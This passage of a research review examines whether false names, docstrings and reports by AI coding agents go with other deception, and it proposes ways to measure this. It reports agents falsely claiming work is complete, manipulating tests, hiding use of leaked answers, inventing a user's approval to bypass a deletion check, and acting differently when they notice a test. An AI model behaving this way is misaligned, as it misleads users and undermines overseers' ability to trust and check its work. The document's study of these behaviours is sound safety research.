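Records contradicted 6 of 42 reports about new agents and 3 of 19 about improved ones, or 15% overall. They contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. All nine false reports were among the 40 claims that the work was complete, so more than one in five of those claims was false. Neither rate is precise, because there were only nine false reports.

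Four of the nine vouched for code that the coding agent had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. In another case, Qwen3.6 reported that all the citations from its web-research agent could be traced to their sources, although the evaluator had told it one round earlier that none of them matched.

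Wang and colleagues didn't count a failure on hidden tests as a false report, because the coding agent hadn't seen those tests.

When coding agents added features to existing AI agents, 13 of the 33 modified agents reported results that their own logs or stored data contradicted. One reported applying a change exactly once, but its log showed that it had never applied the change.

### Descriptions of code changes

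A pull request description is the report that other developers are most likely to read. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* covers 23,247 pull requests by five agents and compares each description with the changed code. It rates them by a weighted score:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope measure is whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The file-type measure is whether the description mentions kinds of files, such as tests, that the agent didn't change. The task-type measure is whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug. A score below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below it. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin.

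None of the three parts compares the described behaviour with the actual behaviour. A pull request that adds `verify_signature` with the description "Adds signature verification" could get nearly full marks because the description is short, the change is small, and "adds" suits a new feature. The 1.7% is therefore not an estimate of how many descriptions contain a false statement.

The study also used an embedding model, which turns the description and the code into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. 60.0% of the same pull requests were highly inconsistent by this measure. The choice of detector changed the rate by a factor of about 35.

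To compare the methods, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. The published scores imply that 42 (7%) were clearly misaligned. The embedding model flagged nearly 400 of the 600, and only 8.3% of its flags were right, so it did barely better than picking pull requests at random. The weighted score had a precision of 0.74 but a recall of only 0.55, so it missed almost half of the misaligned descriptions. The 1.7% is much more credible than the 60%, but it still depends on where the researchers set the cutoff.

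The researchers also sorted 432 descriptions that they had judged partly or wholly misaligned. Of these, 45.4% included changes that weren't in the code, 22.0% left out important changes, and 18.8% were generic or unfinished text. Some of the changes missing from the code may have been plans. An agent that describes its plan, opens the pull request and then stops has published a false description, though not necessarily on purpose. The researchers advise reviewers to check that a pull request isn't empty and to look out for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

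Developers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others, but false descriptions may not be the reason. More than half of the highly inconsistent ones came from Copilot, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those, perhaps because many contained no finished work. Inconsistency was still linked to lower acceptance after the study controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but these controls don't fully capture whether the work was finished.

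A commit message is a short description of a saved change in a project's history. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well six open language models could detect false commit messages. They had a language model alter accurate messages in seven ways, for example by changing "add" to "remove" or naming a file that hadn't changed. The six models caught 86% of the altered messages on average but also flagged 36% of the accurate ones. At these rates, if one commit message in 20 were false, only about one in nine flagged messages would be false.

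The models were best at spotting a wrong component, file or operation, and worst at spotting a false purpose. Comments that give reasons pose the same difficulty.

False commit messages can do real damage. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 commit to the JavaScript library event-stream that looked like a routine update. It added a package with hidden code that stole the keys to people's Bitcoin wallets, and nobody noticed for months.

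### Silence about known failures

Researchers can also decide in advance what an honest report should mention, as Anthropic did in its code summary test, from the same system card as its lazy investigation test. Anthropic gave models the record of a partly failed coding session and asked them to summarize the work as if it were their own. In some sessions a test still failed, in others a requested feature was missing, and in others the agent had made a design decision without approval. The user asked for a status report or a pull request description, sometimes adding "Looks like you did a great job!", but never asked about problems.

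Claude Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important events 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's summary of Anthropic's June system card, gives rates of 4.6% for the model Anthropic released that month and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

The improvement is large, but this evaluation, like the one for lazy investigation, uses short sessions. The models also didn't produce the sessions, and mistakes may be easier for a model to report when it didn't make them. A failing test is plainly visible in the record, while an agent in OverclaimBench has to keep track of files it never opened. Opus 5, a later model than Opus 4.8, misled users in 59% of its incomplete OverclaimBench reviews, so a good result on one evaluation doesn't guarantee honest reports on another.

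Another Anthropic test gives some evidence that models can recognize they used leaked answers even when they don't report it. In June, Anthropic had models solve problems on its internal systems, where they could come across leaked answers. Even with explicit instructions to report leaks, Claude Mythos 5 didn't report them in about 25% of the episodes in which it saw one. All the Claude models became less likely to mention using leaked information when their instructions called this cheating. But when a user asked afterwards, they admitted using it in the vast majority of cases.

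The models could therefore usually give a true account of what they had seen, even when they hadn't volunteered it. This supports checking a docstring by asking the agent about its code at the point in the session where it wrote the docstring. If an agent leaves out that `verify_signature` accepts forgeries but says so when asked, it probably wasn't mistaken about the function.

### Why the rates differ

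| Source | Unit judged | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that left files untouched | Text returned by the agent's tools | 80.4% misleading |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports from real sessions | Conversation and tool results before the report | 37.24% with an unfaithful claim |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports on building or improving AI agents | Agent's actions, delivered files and feedback | 15% contradicted |
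| Anthropic | Summaries of flawed sessions | Failures in the session's record | 3.7% silent for Opus 4.8, 27.6% for Mythos Preview |
| *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* | Pull request descriptions | Changed code | 1.7% highly inconsistent |

The highest rate covers only reviews that the agent left incomplete. Across all 1,140 OverclaimBench runs, including the complete ones, 55% of reports were misleading. The rate from real sessions depends on whether reports or claims are counted, since 37% of reports but only about a fifth of claims were unfaithful.

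The lowest rate comes from the only study in the table that had no record of the agents' work. A description's claim that all the tests had passed couldn't be checked against the changed code. Many of the false reports in the other studies were similar claims about what the agent had read, run or delivered.

### What differs for names and comments

Names and comments mostly describe what code does, so an investigator can check them against the code without the agent's record. This is a considerable advantage because companies and developers seldom publish those records, while anyone can download a public project's code. But the investigator still needs the record to judge whether the agent was honest.

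The investigator may have to run the code, though. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade the source code of newly built AI agents without running it, and it rated code that did nothing useful about as highly as code that worked. Leaving aside the weakest coding agent, programs that scored zero in use averaged 44.2 out of 100 and the others 45.8.

People also keep reading in-code text for longer. Few will look up an agent's final message a year later, but anyone who opens the file will see the docstring. Commit messages last as long as the project's history, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, they describe a change from one version to the next, while comments describe a single version. If somebody later removes a signature check, the message "Add signature check" is still true of the commit that added it, but a docstring that mentions the check becomes false. So if an old commit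 message is false, it was false when it was written, which makes it better evidence about its author than a false docstring of the same age.

Yang and colleagues note that an agent resuming a long task relies on earlier reports, so a false report can mislead agents as well as people. Those reports mainly reach agents that continue the same task, while a docstring reaches any agent that opens the file, including one that works for somebody else and has no reason to look for the original report. People rely on docstrings and comments too. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a programmer trusted a comment that described behaviour the AI-generated code didn't have.

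Training may also affect reports and comments differently. Smyth and colleagues suggest that models overclaim because training rewards work that looks complete. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its model o3, and responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. If the people or programs grading an agent's work read its final message but skip its comments, training gives the agent more reason to exaggerate in the message than in the comments. Its comments could then be more truthful than its reports, unless it puts the same false sentence in both.

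## Do false names and comments go with deception elsewhere?

None of the studies described so far tested the same agents for false names and comments as well as for other kinds of deception. Researchers have compared how often models deceive in different kinds of work, and have changed a model's training to see whether the model becomes less honest elsewhere. This evidence is indirect because nearly all of it concerns reports, answers and attempts to cheat tests, not text inside code.

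False names and comments could be linked to other deception across models or within one model, and either link could exist without the other. If the link holds across models, those that write more false docstrings also deceive more in other ways, which matters to a company choosing an agent. If it holds within a model, an agent is more likely to deceive in the same sessions in which it writes a false docstring. This matters to someone who has found a falsely named function, such as `verify_signature`, in a pull request and wonders whether to believe the rest of it.

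### Nine models and three kinds of task

The best available comparison between models comes from DecepEval, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues that gives agents visible and hidden tests. It has three families of tasks:

- **Coding.** The agent completes, changes or tests functions from 16 real Python projects. It deceives if, for example, it manipulates the tests to make faulty work look finished.
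- **Tool use.** The agent uses tools and reports the results. Some tools fail with a clear error message, and an agent might claim to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file didn't exist.
- **Long-horizon work.** The agent carries out a long process in which new facts arrive and should make it correct earlier records. It may instead hide the earlier mistake.

Each of the 1,532 tasks comes in two versions. The neutral version contains routine instructions. The induced version adds a reason or an opening to deceive: pressure, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. In one case, an editor warns that missing a deadline means failure and possible replacement. The facts, files and tools stay the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model deceived, first in the neutral version and then in the induced one:

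| Model | Coding | Tool use | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.2 → 28.0 | 7.1 → 66.6 | 54.7 → 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2 → 68.1 | 11.1 → 36.2 | 53.1 → 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.6 → 31.7 | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.1 → 27.3 | 4.5 → 45.5 | 5.5 → 84.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.2 → 43.5 | 19.1 → 78.4 | 50.5 → 98.5 |
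| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4.3 → 21.9 | 23.8 → 80.6 | 21.7 → 99.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 2.2 → 10.7 | 4.9 → 27.1 | 33.1 → 94.0 |

If deceptiveness were a general trait, the models that deceive most in coding should also deceive most in the other two families. Xu and colleagues don't give correlations between the families, so the ones below are a separate calculation from their published rates. A rank correlation puts the nine models in order for each family and compares the two orders:

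ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no relation between them. For coding and long-horizon work under neutral conditions, the squared differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/720 = 0.75.

| Families compared | Neutral | Induced |
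|---|---|---|
| Coding and tool use | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Coding and long-horizon | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Tool use and long-horizon | 0.53 | 0.67 |

With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant, and only one of the six does, at 0.75. Even that one depends on the three Claude models, which have the three highest neutral rates in coding and three of the four highest in long-horizon work. They come from one company and probably share much of their training, so they aren't three independent cases. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.31. The negative correlations under inducement also depend on the Claude models, and become positive without them, at 0.37 and 0.20.

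For a measure based on ordinary code, the most relevant comparison is between neutral coding and the induced versions of the other families, because it tests whether a model's behaviour in routine programming predicts what it does elsewhere when it has a reason to deceive. The correlations are −0.10 for tool use and −0.18 for long-horizon work, so routine programming was not a useful predictor in this sample.

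Nine models are too few to rule out a link. If the true correlation were 0.4, fewer than one in five studies of this size would find a significant result, and raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 50 models. The null results from the census of 59 projects have the same weakness.

The coding family is also only a rough substitute for a measure of whether names and comments are truthful. It measures whether agents exploit tests and misrepresent the outcome, and does not score in-code text separately.

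Claude Fable 5, itself a Claude model, judged which agents had deceived. Undue strictness towards Claude models could explain their high deception rates in coding, but leniency could not.

### More honest in one test, less in another

Anthropic found a similar pattern in a single model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. In results published in September, the model was more honest than its predecessors about finishing its work but less honest when somebody pushed it to say something false.

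In an automated audit, another Claude model put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated sessions, some with real tools and Anthropic's own code, and a judge model scored its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that a task was complete or to misrepresent files and tool results. It was about as likely as other recent models to mislead users in most other ways the audit scored.

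Training records are broadly consistent with this. Anthropic used a classifier to find sessions in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. In environments that several models shared, it flagged 0.59% of sessions for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are low because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases, and it probably misses many false reports.

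The second finding comes from MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It stayed honest about 85% of the time, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5.

Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, lied about their own work more often in training than Mythos 5.1 did, yet both scored higher on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, gives their MASK scores as 90.3% and 89.1%. Digital Applied also reported a sharp fall in dishonest summaries of coding sessions between Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic's June model, but the MASK score rose by only about two points.

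Anthropic's explanation for the fall in MASK scores makes the split less puzzling. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to assert something false when told to by a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. For example, it recognized in its written reasoning that the moon landing wasn't faked, but wrote the requested text anyway because it considered the request "low-harm". Nobody asks a coding agent to write a false docstring in an ordinary session, so a low MASK score may predict false comments only when a developer asks for them, such as by telling the agent never to mention a product's known faults.

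Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on MASK but was significantly more likely to use a leaked answer without telling the user. Anthropic tested this by giving models coding tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the project, such as in a newer version of a package or in a reverted change. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. So a model that rarely contradicts its beliefs under pressure may still not say where its code came from.

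The same reversals appear between benchmarks. In OverclaimBench, Opus 5 had the best record on incomplete reviews and the GPT-5.6 models had some of the worst. In DecepEval, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest neutral rate in all three families, while Opus 5 had the second-highest rate in coding and the highest in long-horizon work.

Honesty may depend on the audience as well as the task. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a session in which a check required the user's approval before a deletion. The model supplied an invented quotation from the user, beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please". In another session, it started a second agent with a message that falsely claimed to come from the user personally. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, so they are weak evidence of how it usually behaves. But in both sessions the model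 wrote the false text for software or another agent. Software and agents also use docstrings, so a test that looks only at final messages to people could miss false text of this kind.

Honesty tests are also less reliable if models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the session as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says little, cheema notes, about whether this makes the models look better or worse. If models behave better in audits than in ordinary work, audit results may not match the truthfulness of their code, even if honesty and truthful code go together in daily use.

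### Can bad training spread?

The strongest argument for a link is that false names and comments could have the same cause as deception elsewhere. If training rewards an agent for making unfinished work look finished, the agent may learn to do this generally, in docstrings, reports and answers.

Experiments on emergent misalignment support part of this argument. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples from one narrow field also behaves badly in others. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu and colleagues credit Betley and colleagues with identifying the effect in 2025, in models trained to write insecure code. Hu and colleagues then tested whether such training also makes models dishonest.

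The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on examples from programming, mathematics and medicine. Each field had a normal, a subtly bad and a severely bad set of examples. They then tested the resulting models on three parts of MASK and on DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its reasoning and belief.

Training on bad code lowered honesty on MASK's disinformation tasks from 71.2 to 36.8 out of 100. On the tasks about supplied facts, training on bad mathematics lowered honesty from 56.9 to 34.3, and training on bad medical advice lowered it from 55.1 to 38.0. None of these MASK tasks involves programming, so the training must have changed something other than the skill of writing code.

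The results from DeceptionBench are weaker, particularly for code:

| Training examples | Normal | Subtly bad | Severely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

The figures are deception rates. The model's rate before any of this training was 26.9%, so severely bad code left it unchanged. The percentages seem to come from fewer than 200 test cases per model, so the seven-point rise from normal to subtly bad code could easily be chance. The twelve-point rise for medicine is more convincing. In one exception on MASK, bad mathematics didn't lower honesty on the disinformation tasks.

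A second experiment mixed bad medical examples into ordinary training data. With 1% bad examples, honesty scores fell by a quarter for the small model Qwen2.5 and by 8% for Llama, compared with the untouched models. On DeceptionBench, Llama deceived less with 5% bad examples (21.1%) than with none (25.7%). The effect occurs in some settings, but its size varies too much between models and tests to predict it for a current coding agent.

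This experiment helps answer the objection that dishonest models may just be worse models. Llama solved 62.8% of a set of programming problems after training on ordinary data alone and 64.6% after training on ordinary data plus a fifth as many bad examples. Qwen2.5's programming score also barely changed. Training can therefore lower a model's honesty without lowering its programming ability.

None of this concerns false descriptions of code. The programming examples taught the model to write bad code, and the comments in that code may or may not have been accurate. A closer experiment would train two copies of a model on the same functions, one with true docstrings and the other with false ones. If the second copy lied more on MASK or exaggerated more in its work reports, training on false docstrings would have caused dishonesty elsewhere. The reverse experiment would train a model to lie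 about historical facts and test whether its docstrings became less truthful.

Evidence from commercial training is suggestive, but it concerns cheating more than false statements. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer, and some of the training environments showed a login screen but supplied no password. Training rewarded the model for guessing common passwords and, in extreme cases, for creating new access keys. Anthropic then gave its models similar tasks in environments that hadn't had this flaw. Every released Claude model it tested tried to get credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs.

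Anthropic concludes that the habit had spread from the flawed environments to others. But every released Claude model did the same, so this comparison includes no model without the habit and can't show how much of it came from those environments. Guessing a password also isn't a false statement. If rewarded cheating spread easily to false reports, one might expect Mythos 5.1 to make more false claims of completion than its predecessors, but it made fewer.

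A study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues gives a more direct example. A small model learned to cheat and then more often described the cheat as a safeguard. But the cheat and the false description were about the same code, so this doesn't show that the model had become less honest about anything else.

### Ability and circumstances

The rates of false docstrings and false reports could also be correlated across models because models differ in capability. More capable models make fewer mistakes, including mistakes about what their code does and what they have finished. Weaker models could therefore write more false docstrings and more false reports even if no model ever lies.

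Suppose capability has a correlation of −0.7 with the rate of false docstrings and −0.7 with the rate of false reports. If nothing else connects them, the two rates will have a correlation of

(−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49

A study that found a correlation of 0.49 might look like good evidence that honesty is a trait, even if both of its measures reflected only capability. This is more likely when the study compares several generations of models, because capability rises with each release and companies also improve their training against false reports. Claude models' false reports about their own work became rarer over several releases, and any other fault that became rarer over the same period would correlate with them.

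However, capability's relationship to deception varies by task. Xu and colleagues compared each model's deception rates with its score on a related benchmark. More capable models generally deceived less under inducement in tool use but tended to deceive slightly more in coding, perhaps because finding a way around a test takes skill. Capability could therefore hide a real link between deception in the two areas as easily as create a false one. If a capable model is better both at telling the truth about its tools and at exploiting tests, its deception rates in the two areas will differ however honest it is in general.

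Capability also doesn't explain the whole pattern. Claude models deceived more in coding under inducement than GPT models of similar coding ability, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had similar rates in all three families despite different capability scores. Shared training is a plausible reason. It seems to have given both Claude models high rates in coding and fairly low ones in induced tool use, rather than making them more or less honest in general.

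In coding and tool use, the instructions affected deception at least as much as the choice of model. In coding, inducement raised the average deception rate by 27.6 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by only 20.6 points under neutral conditions. In tool use, inducement raised the rate by 41.6 points, compared with a 21.6-point gap between models under neutral conditions.

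The models' ranking also changes when deception is induced. The rank correlation between neutral and induced deception, calculated from the same published rates, is 0.63 in coding, 0.48 in tool use and −0.10 in long-horizon work. In long-horizon work, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest neutral rate but the highest induced rate. Several models deceived in nearly every induced long-horizon task, so small differences decide their order there, but a model's neutral rate still doesn't predict how it will respond to temptation. If it can't predict that within one kind of task, a rate of false docstrings is unlikely to predict it across different kinds.

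Stronger temptation doesn't always lead to more deception. Xu and colleagues gave Opus 5 tool-use tasks that offered a reward for deceiving, then added pressure, conflicting goals and weak checking one at a time. Its deception rate fell from 58.7% with the reward alone to 19.3% with all four, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that the combination made the request look like an obvious attempt at manipulation. Ordinary programming is more like the reward-only condition, because the agent gains from appearing to finish the feature the user wants and nothing in the request looks suspicious.

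To tell dishonesty from a lack of ability, an investigator needs to know whether the agent recognized that its statement was false. Anthropic has tried to find this out with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had no way to run the game. The tool's output at that point described the model as inventing the experiment. If similar readings could show whether an agent knew that its docstring was false, researchers could leave honest mistakes out of the comparison. However, the translation may be wrong, and Anthropic selected the sessions it examined largely because its monitoring had already flagged them as concerning.

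### Comparing runs of one model

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by comparing repeated runs of one model instead of different models, since the model's capability and training are then the same in every run. Researchers would also need to hold task difficulty fixed, because hard tasks can produce a misleading correlation.

Suppose an agent does 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. On easy tasks, it writes a false docstring 2% of the time and a false report 5% of the time. On hard tasks, the rates are 20% and 40%. Within each group, the two are unrelated:

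| Tasks | Runs with a false docstring | False reports among them | Runs with a true docstring | False reports among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 1 (5%) | 980 | 49 (5%) |
| Hard | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| All | 220 | 81 (37%) | 1,780 | 369 (21%) |

When tasks of all difficulties are pooled, runs with a false docstring are almost twice as likely as other runs to contain a false report. Among tasks of the same difficulty, a false docstring does not help predict a false report. A reviewer who didn't know how hard a task was could still use false docstrings as a warning sign, but of a difficult task rather than a dishonest agent.

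A better experiment would give one model the same task many times. For the signature check, it could work like this:

1. Set up a project in which the cryptography library never installs, so that every run meets the same obstacle.
2. Also ask the agent to review a separate folder of documents and report how much of it it read.
3. Keep the runs in which the agent leaves the signature check missing, and test whether its function names and docstrings claim that the check is there.
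4. Use the record of tool calls to find out whether the agent told the truth about the documents.
5. Compare false reports about the documents in runs with truthful and untruthful descriptions of the code.

The second request matters because the agent's report must cover a different subject from the docstring. If an agent writes a false docstring about the signature check and repeats the claim in its final message, both statements express the same belief or the same lie. The two would correlate strongly even in an agent that was truthful about everything else. Reading documents is unrelated to installing a library, so a link between false statements about each would be better evidence of a general tendency to deceive in that session.

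Chance differences between runs can still distort the results. The agent might spend most of a long session trying to install the library and have less room left in its context for the documents. That would make it more likely both to lose track of the missing check and to forget which files it had read. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing runs of similar length, or by giving the agent the two jobs in a random order.

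The experiment needs many runs. Suppose the agent writes a false docstring in 20% of the runs that leave the check missing, and misreports the documents in 40% of the runs with a false docstring and 30% of those without one. Researchers would need about 1,100 runs that leave the check missing for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 2% of them had a false docstring, they would need nearly 9,000. This is expensive but much easier than finding 50 comparable models from unrelated developers. The result would apply only to the model tested, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment on several others before using false docstrings to compare agents.

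DecepEval provides material for a simpler version. Xu and colleagues have released its paired tasks, which keep the facts and files the same but change the reason to deceive. Other researchers could run the coding pairs and check the names and docstrings in the code. If false descriptions were more common in the versions meant to induce deception, at least some of them would depend on the agent's incentives, not just its ability. If the rate stayed the same while the agent exploited more tests, false names and comments would be a poor sign of the kind of deception DecepEval measures.

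A further experiment could test whether a false docstring makes later deception more likely. Researchers would stop each session just after the agent had written a false docstring and make two copies. In one copy, they would replace the docstring with a true one, both in the code and in the agent's record of the session. Both copies would then continue with the unrelated review. If the agent misreported the documents more often in the copies with the false docstring, the docstring itself would have influenced what followed. If the rates were equal, a false docstring could still predict deception, because the same earlier events might have led the agent to both.

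## How could the measure be built, and how could agents game it?

Researchers need a fixed way to count false names and comments before they can test whether these predict other deception. No published study appears to have built one, but methods exist for each part. The procedure proposed below combines them. It needs the code an agent wrote and, to judge honesty as well as truthfulness, the transcripts of its sessions.

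### From functions to verdicts

1. Give every agent the same tasks, tools and instructions. Draw a random sample of the functions it wrote, with their names and comments.
2. Have a language model split this text into separate claims. Keep the claims that the code's behaviour could contradict, and set aside reasons, plans and opinions. For names, write down beforehand what a caller would expect of words such as "verify" or "save".
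3. Have a second model describe what each function does, with the agent's names hidden and its comments removed.
4. Have a third model, which doesn't see the code, mark the claims that the description contradicts.
5. Test the marked claims by running the code on an input for which the claim and the description predict different results. If the code won't run, record the claim as untested.
6. Have people judge a random subsample of the functions, including some without any marks. They shouldn't know which agent wrote the code or what the models concluded.
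7. For each claim that turns out to be false, search the transcript for evidence against it that the agent saw before it submitted its work.

People have to check unmarked functions because otherwise nobody knows how many false claims the models missed. This is slow, because if 5% of functions have a mismatch, people must check about 2,000 functions to find 100 mismatches. Researchers could save time by planting false docstrings and counting how many the detector catches. They could validate the planted docstrings the way Smyth and colleagues validated the defects in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model reading only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped doing so once they had repaired the file. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so they can't fully replace the human check.

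OverclaimBench is also a good model for the last step, because its judge gets a program-generated list of untouched files instead of the transcript. For docstrings, a program could extract the failed tests and error messages. The judge would then compare each false claim with that list, without reading the agent's explanation of why its work was fine.

### Two scores

The first score measures truthfulness and the second is a step towards honesty:

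false-claim rate = false claims / checkable claims

evidence share = false claims that the agent had evidence against / false claims

The name and docstring of `verify_signature` make four checkable claims: that the function verifies a signature, that the check is cryptographic, that a valid signature yields True, and that an invalid one yields False. All but the third are false, so the false-claim rate is 75%. The code itself counts as evidence here because any competent model can read `return True`, so the evidence share is 100%.

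The evidence share, which is the fraction of an agent's false claims that it had evidence against, is misleading by itself. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 checkable claims. The first makes 50 false claims and had evidence against 10 of them, while the second makes 10 and had evidence against five. The second agent has the higher evidence share, at 50% against 20%, although it contradicted its own evidence half as often. Multiplying the evidence share by the rate of false claims gives the share of all checkable claims that the agent made against its evidence, which is 1% for the first agent and 0.5% for the second. Of these figures, this product is the closest to a rate of dishonesty. The evidence share is also imprecise when false claims are rare. With five out of ten, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%.

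### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Suppose an agent wrote 10,000 functions, and 500 of them (5%) have a false name or comment. A detector catches 80% of these and also flags 10% of the sound functions:

| | False text | Sound text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags are right, a precision of about 30%. The flag rate is 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate.

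Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can still recover the true rate. If θ is the true share of functions with false text, the flags consist of the real cases that the detector catches and its false alarms:

flag rate = recall × θ + false-alarm rate × (1 − θ)

Specificity is the share of sound functions that the detector correctly passes, here 0.90. Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1) = (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05

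Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which of the 1,350 flags are right, so an investigator still has to test individual functions before accusing an agent.

The correction doesn't always make much difference. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for agents, uses a classifier that flagged 26.1% of the add-ons it scanned. On a hand-checked set of 200, its recall was 82.5% and its specificity 94.2%. The corrected rate is 26.5%, because the missed cases and false alarms almost cancelled out. When real cases are rare, as false docstrings probably are, most flags are false alarms, and the corrected rate is much lower than the flagged rate.

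The result then depends heavily on the estimated false-alarm rate. If investigators put it at 12% instead of 10%, the formula gives 2.2% instead of 5%, and at 13.5% it gives zero. If they estimated the rate from 200 sound functions that people had checked, that estimate alone would make the result uncertain by about six percentage points either way, more than the 5% they want to measure. With 2,000 functions, the uncertainty would fall to about two points. Checking 2,000 functions at ten minutes each, which is within the range DocPrism's developers needed, would take more than 300 hours.

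Running the code gives a precise figure with less manual checking. If tests clear nine out of ten false alarms but also wrongly clear a quarter of the real cases, recall falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 1%. The detector then makes 395 flags, of which 300 are right, and checking 200 sound functions by hand reduces the uncertainty to about two points.

No formula can recover the true defect rate if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines language models as judges of customer-facing agents, describes a batch in which this happened and concludes that a measured rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. It also estimates that when a judge with low recall reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

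The correction also assumes that the error rates from the hand-checked functions apply to all the others. If the detector makes more mistakes on long functions and people mostly checked short ones, the corrected rate will be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends choosing the items for human checking by the same random procedure as the main sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption when it applies error rates from 164 hand-labelled pairs of items to 65,704 pairs, and it lists this as a limitation.

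### Why one correction can't rank several agents

Detectors make different mistakes on different agents' code. DocPrism, for example, would probably raise more false alarms on an agent that splits its work into many small functions. Suppose agent A writes this way and agent B writes longer functions, so that the detector's false-alarm rate is 10% for A and 6% for B. Its recall is 80% for both. An investigator who measured the error rates only on A's code and used them for both agents would get these results:

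| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of false text | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Flag rate | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Corrected with the agent's own error rates | 5.0% | 7.0% |

Agent B writes more false text than A, but the shared correction makes it look about three times as truthful.

Errors by a language model judge have reversed the ranking of two real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points, still in the wrong direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

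This happened because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the correction formula. A J of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. But similar values of J don't guarantee a fair comparison. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

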